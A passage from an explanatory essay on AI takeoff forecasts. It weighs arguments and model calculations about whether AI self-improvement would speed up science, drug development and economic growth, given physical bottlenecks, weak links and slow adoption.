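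### Disagreements that better numbers would not settle

In many of these disputes, the two sides could agree on which parameter to measure and still disagree about its value. Davidson and Houlden expect a software intelligence explosion to last for at least several tenfold gains in efficiency, while the sceptics Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that it would last for more than one. One tenfold gain equals about a year of recent AI progress, so the practical difference is large, but better measurements could narrow the disagreement.

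Other people doubt that a single quantity can represent intelligence. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this means some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, so his model has separate conditions for capability and efficiency.

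In his simulations, efficiency alone passed the test for an explosion 56% of the time, and adding the second condition changed the answer in only about 7% of cases. But his model treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task, so doing a task brilliantly counts the same as doing it adequately at a lower price. If great research consists largely of a few tasks done brilliantly, two numbers may also be too few to test for an explosion.

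Ord raises a more basic problem, which is that a quantity can grow without limit even if the system it describes remains weak in important ways. An AI that never made a mistake on METR's tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience. Even unlimited computing power might not help current methods much in fields where nobody can score the answers reliably. A forecast that correctly predicts its chosen measure could therefore still be wrong about superintelligence.

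Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so AI could become vastly better at making training code faster, and meet every criterion for self-sustaining acceleration, while its ability to run a hospital or develop a drug improved much more slowly.

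## From more capable AI to faster technology in general

Many takeoff forecasters expect that after AI has sped up its own development, abundant machine intelligence will also speed up medicine, energy, materials and manufacturing. This second speedup doesn't need a feedback loop, because AI companies could supply these fields with as many artificial researchers as their chips allow. But much of the research in these fields happens in laboratories, factories and hospitals, where thinking is only part of the work.

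### Three centuries in ten years

The most explicit calculation is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), from the research group Forethought. It starts at the point where AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers together. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI's research effort then grows fivefold every year for a decade, or about ten-million-fold in total. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.5 a year and additional chips a factor of two. The scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI does not accelerate its own progress. Fivefold growth is well below the recent trend, which the paper puts at 25-fold a year, but far above the growth in human research effort, which is only about 4% a year.

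They put this effort into the idea production function with a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4, based on the figures of Bloom and colleagues for the US economy. The implied r is only about 0.3. Even so, technology ends the decade about 50 times as advanced as it began, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual 1.25% a year. (They seem to have updated the model once a year. If effort and technology grow continuously, the same numbers give a 33-fold gain, or 280 years.)

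Past values of λ may not hold for a ten-million-fold increase in effort, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a variant in which growth rises only with the logarithm of effort. Each tenfold increase in effort then adds the same amount to annual growth, about 2.6 percentage points. Growth rises from 1.5% a year to 19.6% by the end of the decade but averages about 10.5%, which adds up to roughly 70 years of ordinary progress. This variant assumes that ideas never get harder to find. Adding back their β of 2.4 reduces the total to about 35 years, and they concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

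Physical equipment matters even more. The table compares these results with two cases in which laboratories, machines and the people who operate them do not increase. In both cases, thinking starts with a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs start with 0.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse take these shares from research spending.

| Assumption | Technology after ten years (start = 1) | Years of ordinary progress |
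|---|---|---|
| Only thinking matters | 33 | 280 |
| Fixed equipment, elasticity of substitution of 1 | 8.4 | 170 |
| Growth rises with the logarithm of effort, ideas get no harder | 2.9 | 70 |
| Growth rises with the logarithm of effort, ideas get harder | 1.7 | 35 |
| Fixed equipment, elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | 1.25 | 18 |

In the last row, unlimited thinking can raise total research effort only 3.3-fold. Progress is still nearly twice as fast as usual, but far from a century in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by supposing that a century of progress would need a 10,000-fold increase in AI effort instead of 1,000-fold. That is enough if thinking can always make up for missing equipment, as in the second row, but otherwise no increase in thinking is enough. However, they expect the amount of equipment to grow, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast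 it could do so.

### What intelligence cannot hurry

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, approaches the same problem without a formula in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon, and he lists the bottlenecks that could keep these returns low.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow and animals take time to age, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second limit is a shortage of data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better without a bigger accelerator.

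Some systems are also too complex to predict. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every day, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only ten days. People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physics sets limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Most of these limits can loosen with time. A clever enough researcher might replace a slow animal experiment with a fast one on cells, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow AI at first, and AI to gradually find ways around them. For biology and medicine, he guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a hundred years of progress into one, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

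His main argument for a speed-up of ten times or more is that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives over half of biology's progress. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests to him that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

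The CRISPR case is good evidence that better thinking can save decades on a particular discovery. It is weaker evidence that hundreds of similar discoveries are waiting, as Amodei believes. Looking back, we notice the neglected ideas that worked and forget the ones that seemed just as promising and failed. (Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, although he worked as a biologist before that.)

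### Developing a drug

Most of Amodei's limits apply to drug development. It begins with finding a target, such as a protein that drives a disease, and designing a molecule that acts on it. Most of this is reading, reasoning and calculation, so AI should help a lot, but poor data can still be a problem. Amodei used to measure proteins in bulk, and he recalls that the measurements were noisy and often didn't show which cells a protein came from.

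Researchers then test the molecule on cells and animals. Growing a cell culture can take days or weeks, and an animal experiment can take months. AI can pick better tests and run more at once, but each test takes as long as before. Someone must also carry out each test, and the laboratory trial with novices suggests that this takes more than good advice.

Trials in people often take years, and Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. Weaker drugs do need larger trials. Suppose 20% of patients with a disease die within a year. A trial needs about 12,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drug that lowers this to 18%, but only about 400 if the drug lowers it to 10%. An AI system that designs much better drugs would therefore shorten trials too, though even the smaller trial would need a year of follow-up.

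The last stage is regulatory review. In the United States, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine came almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice may have been partly responsible for the delay. More capable AI could prepare the documents faster, but officials would have to change the rule to shorten the notice period.

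The table puts these stages together for an imaginary drug that now takes ten years. The durations are only illustrative.

| Stage | Now | AI speeds up the thinking | The drug also works very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3 years | 3 months | 3 months |
| Cells and animals | 1 year | 9 months | 9 months |
| Trials in people | 5 years | 4 years 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
| Regulatory review | 1 year | 9 months | 3 months |
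| Total | 10 years | 6 years 3 months | 2 years 6 months |

Faster thinking alone makes this drug arrive 1.6 times as fast. If the drug also works much better, it arrives four times as fast, mostly because the trials are shorter. Fast progress in medicine therefore depends mostly on whether AI can design much better drugs.

The best precedent is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough, and that about a year per drug fits his forecast if companies develop many drugs at once. But the vaccines worked unusually well, governments gave them priority, and the disease was spreading so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. A drug against ageing would take decades to test unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts lifespan. Amodei admits that AI might double the human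 lifespan within the five to ten years he forecasts, but before anyone could confirm it.

Running more trials at once would produce more drugs, but no single drug would arrive sooner. The trials would also compete for patients and hospital staff. If AI designed a thousand promising cancer drugs in a year, choosing which to test would become a large part of the work.

### Weak links

Economists who model the whole economy usually expect much less from AI than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Output then depends mostly on the "weak links", the tasks that people or machines do worst.

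They estimate that output would see a one-time rise of about 18% if AI could do, instantly and without limit, half of the work people are now paid to do, which is a third of the economy by value. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 50%, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so an unlimited supply of it would add 2% or less to output at an elasticity of 0.5 or below.

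Their historical findings are less discouraging. They estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American businesses from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if those businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the old ones. Most of the gain therefore came from using machines for more tasks, as AI would do if it could quickly take over many new ones.

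In the model, automation also speeds up research, which leads to further automation. If the economy keeps automating at its historical pace, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and people eventually have no tasks left, growth explodes and incomes become infinite around 2060. Even in this case, the explosion takes more than three decades, because the last weak links limit growth until machines take them over.

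These results depend on how quickly firms automated tasks in the past, which is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool for the figures, a step they call "heroic". If the measured pace of automation is halved, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

A more fundamental objection is that AI may automate tasks faster than anything in the historical record, including computers. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because of earlier automation. This is a guess rather than a result from data, but the historical pace of automation can't refute it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*,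 attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Economists and AI optimists could accept the same formula and still disagree about how soon AI will be able to do nearly everything.

Weak links do not delay the dangers of AI in the same way. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that damaging a single link can be very harmful. An AI system that excels only at programming might add little to the economy, but someone could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

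### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A better model can appear suddenly, but people and organisations need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators there want evidence that a system is safe.

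Experience so far is consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But the survey mostly reflects AI that people had to supervise closely. A system that could run a whole project might be easier to adopt, because a firm could hire it like a contractor instead of reorganising its staff around it.

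Averages can also hide sudden changes. The economist Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that firms adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and that productivity in their industry then rises rapidly for a short time. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. If AI follows this pattern, steady progress in AI could cause bursts of growth in one industry after another, rather than a smooth acceleration of the whole economy.

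Slow adoption is a stronger objection to rapid economic growth than to rapid invention. A drug company can use AI in its own laboratories without waiting for other industries to adopt it. But some technologies improve largely through being made and used. Since 1976, the price of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. On these figures, panels became about 27% cheaper with each doubling of capacity. Some of this came from research and some from manufacturers learning through experience, which slow adoption would delay.

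### Ways around the limits

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's several replies to these objections is that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set the pace. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, they argue, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might supply a century's worth. That is a fair claim about knowledge, but in the economy a field that becomes very productive can shrink in importance. People did not eat ten times as much when farming became ten times as productive, and farming now makes up less than 1% of American output. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this in a footnote.

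They also expect simulation to replace many physical experiments, for example in designing materials or training robots. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, which shows how much experimental work this can save. But it depended on a large archive of measured structures, and nobody has a comparable archive of what new drugs do in the human body, so researchers would have to run many real trials before they could simulate them. Simulation may be more promising for materials when physicists already know the equations and mostly lack computing power.

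When experiments are scarce, researchers can also think much harder about each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing experiments and analysing the results. As in AI research, this could make each experiment more useful, but researchers would still have to run it.

Experiments run in parallel can sometimes replace experiments run in sequence. Suppose a project needs ten experiments, each taking a month and having two possible results, and each result determines which experiment comes next. The project takes ten months if the experiments are run one after another. If the laboratory instead ran the next experiment together with both of its possible follow-ups each month, it would finish in five months and run 15 experiments. To finish in one month, it would have to run all 1,023 experiments that might be relevant. A moderate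 speed-up therefore requires relatively few extra experiments, but the number grows rapidly for larger ones. The method fails if nobody can tell in advance what the follow-up experiments would be.

Robots offer the most direct solution because they could increase the physical inputs. In the last row of the first table, fixed equipment limited a decade's progress to 18 years' worth. To get a century's worth, laboratories, machines and the labour to run them would have to grow by about 90% a year, or roughly 600-fold over the decade.

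MacAskill and Moorhouse think growth on this scale is possible. They suppose that a robot costs $100,000, works around the clock, and replaces five shifts of labour that each cost $50,000 a year. After running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months. This assumes the robot is as capable as the workers it replaces, but they compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

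Factories also take time to build. In another of their examples, automated factories take two years to produce new ones, and the total number doubles about every two and a half years. If all of a laboratory's equipment grew at that pace from the start, the decade would yield roughly 40 years of progress. That is a large acceleration but well short of a century, and people would have to build the first robots and factories before this growth could begin.

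### Faster AI without faster technology

All of these calculations assume that AI which gets better at AI research also gets better at other research. Cunningham and colleagues drop this assumption by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which feed the loop, from broad ones, which do not. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate then depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to them and whether that contribution shrinks as algorithms improve.

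In the fastest loop from the section on growth theory, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 23%. If each doubling also reduces the effect of a further 1% efficiency gain on broad capabilities by 30%, the growth rate of broad capabilities is multiplied by 1.23 × 0.7 = 0.86, a fall of 14% per doubling. Research at AI companies would accelerate, while AI's usefulness to a steelworks or a hospital would grow more and more slowly.

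Such a split is plausible because AI learns most easily where checking results takes little time or effort. A company cannot quickly find out whether a new alloy will survive twenty years in a power station, so it has little feedback for training a model to do that work. More efficient algorithms would help the model learn from existing data, but someone would still have to collect the data it lacks.

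Cunningham and colleagues admit that the sharp division between narrow and broad capabilities is a simplification. They think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check, and might eventually spread to other work. General reasoning skills learned on such problems could help a model design an experiment or notice a flaw in one. Researchers would first see how far these skills carry over in fields like chemistry, where AI can propose a molecule in seconds and a laboratory can often test it within weeks.
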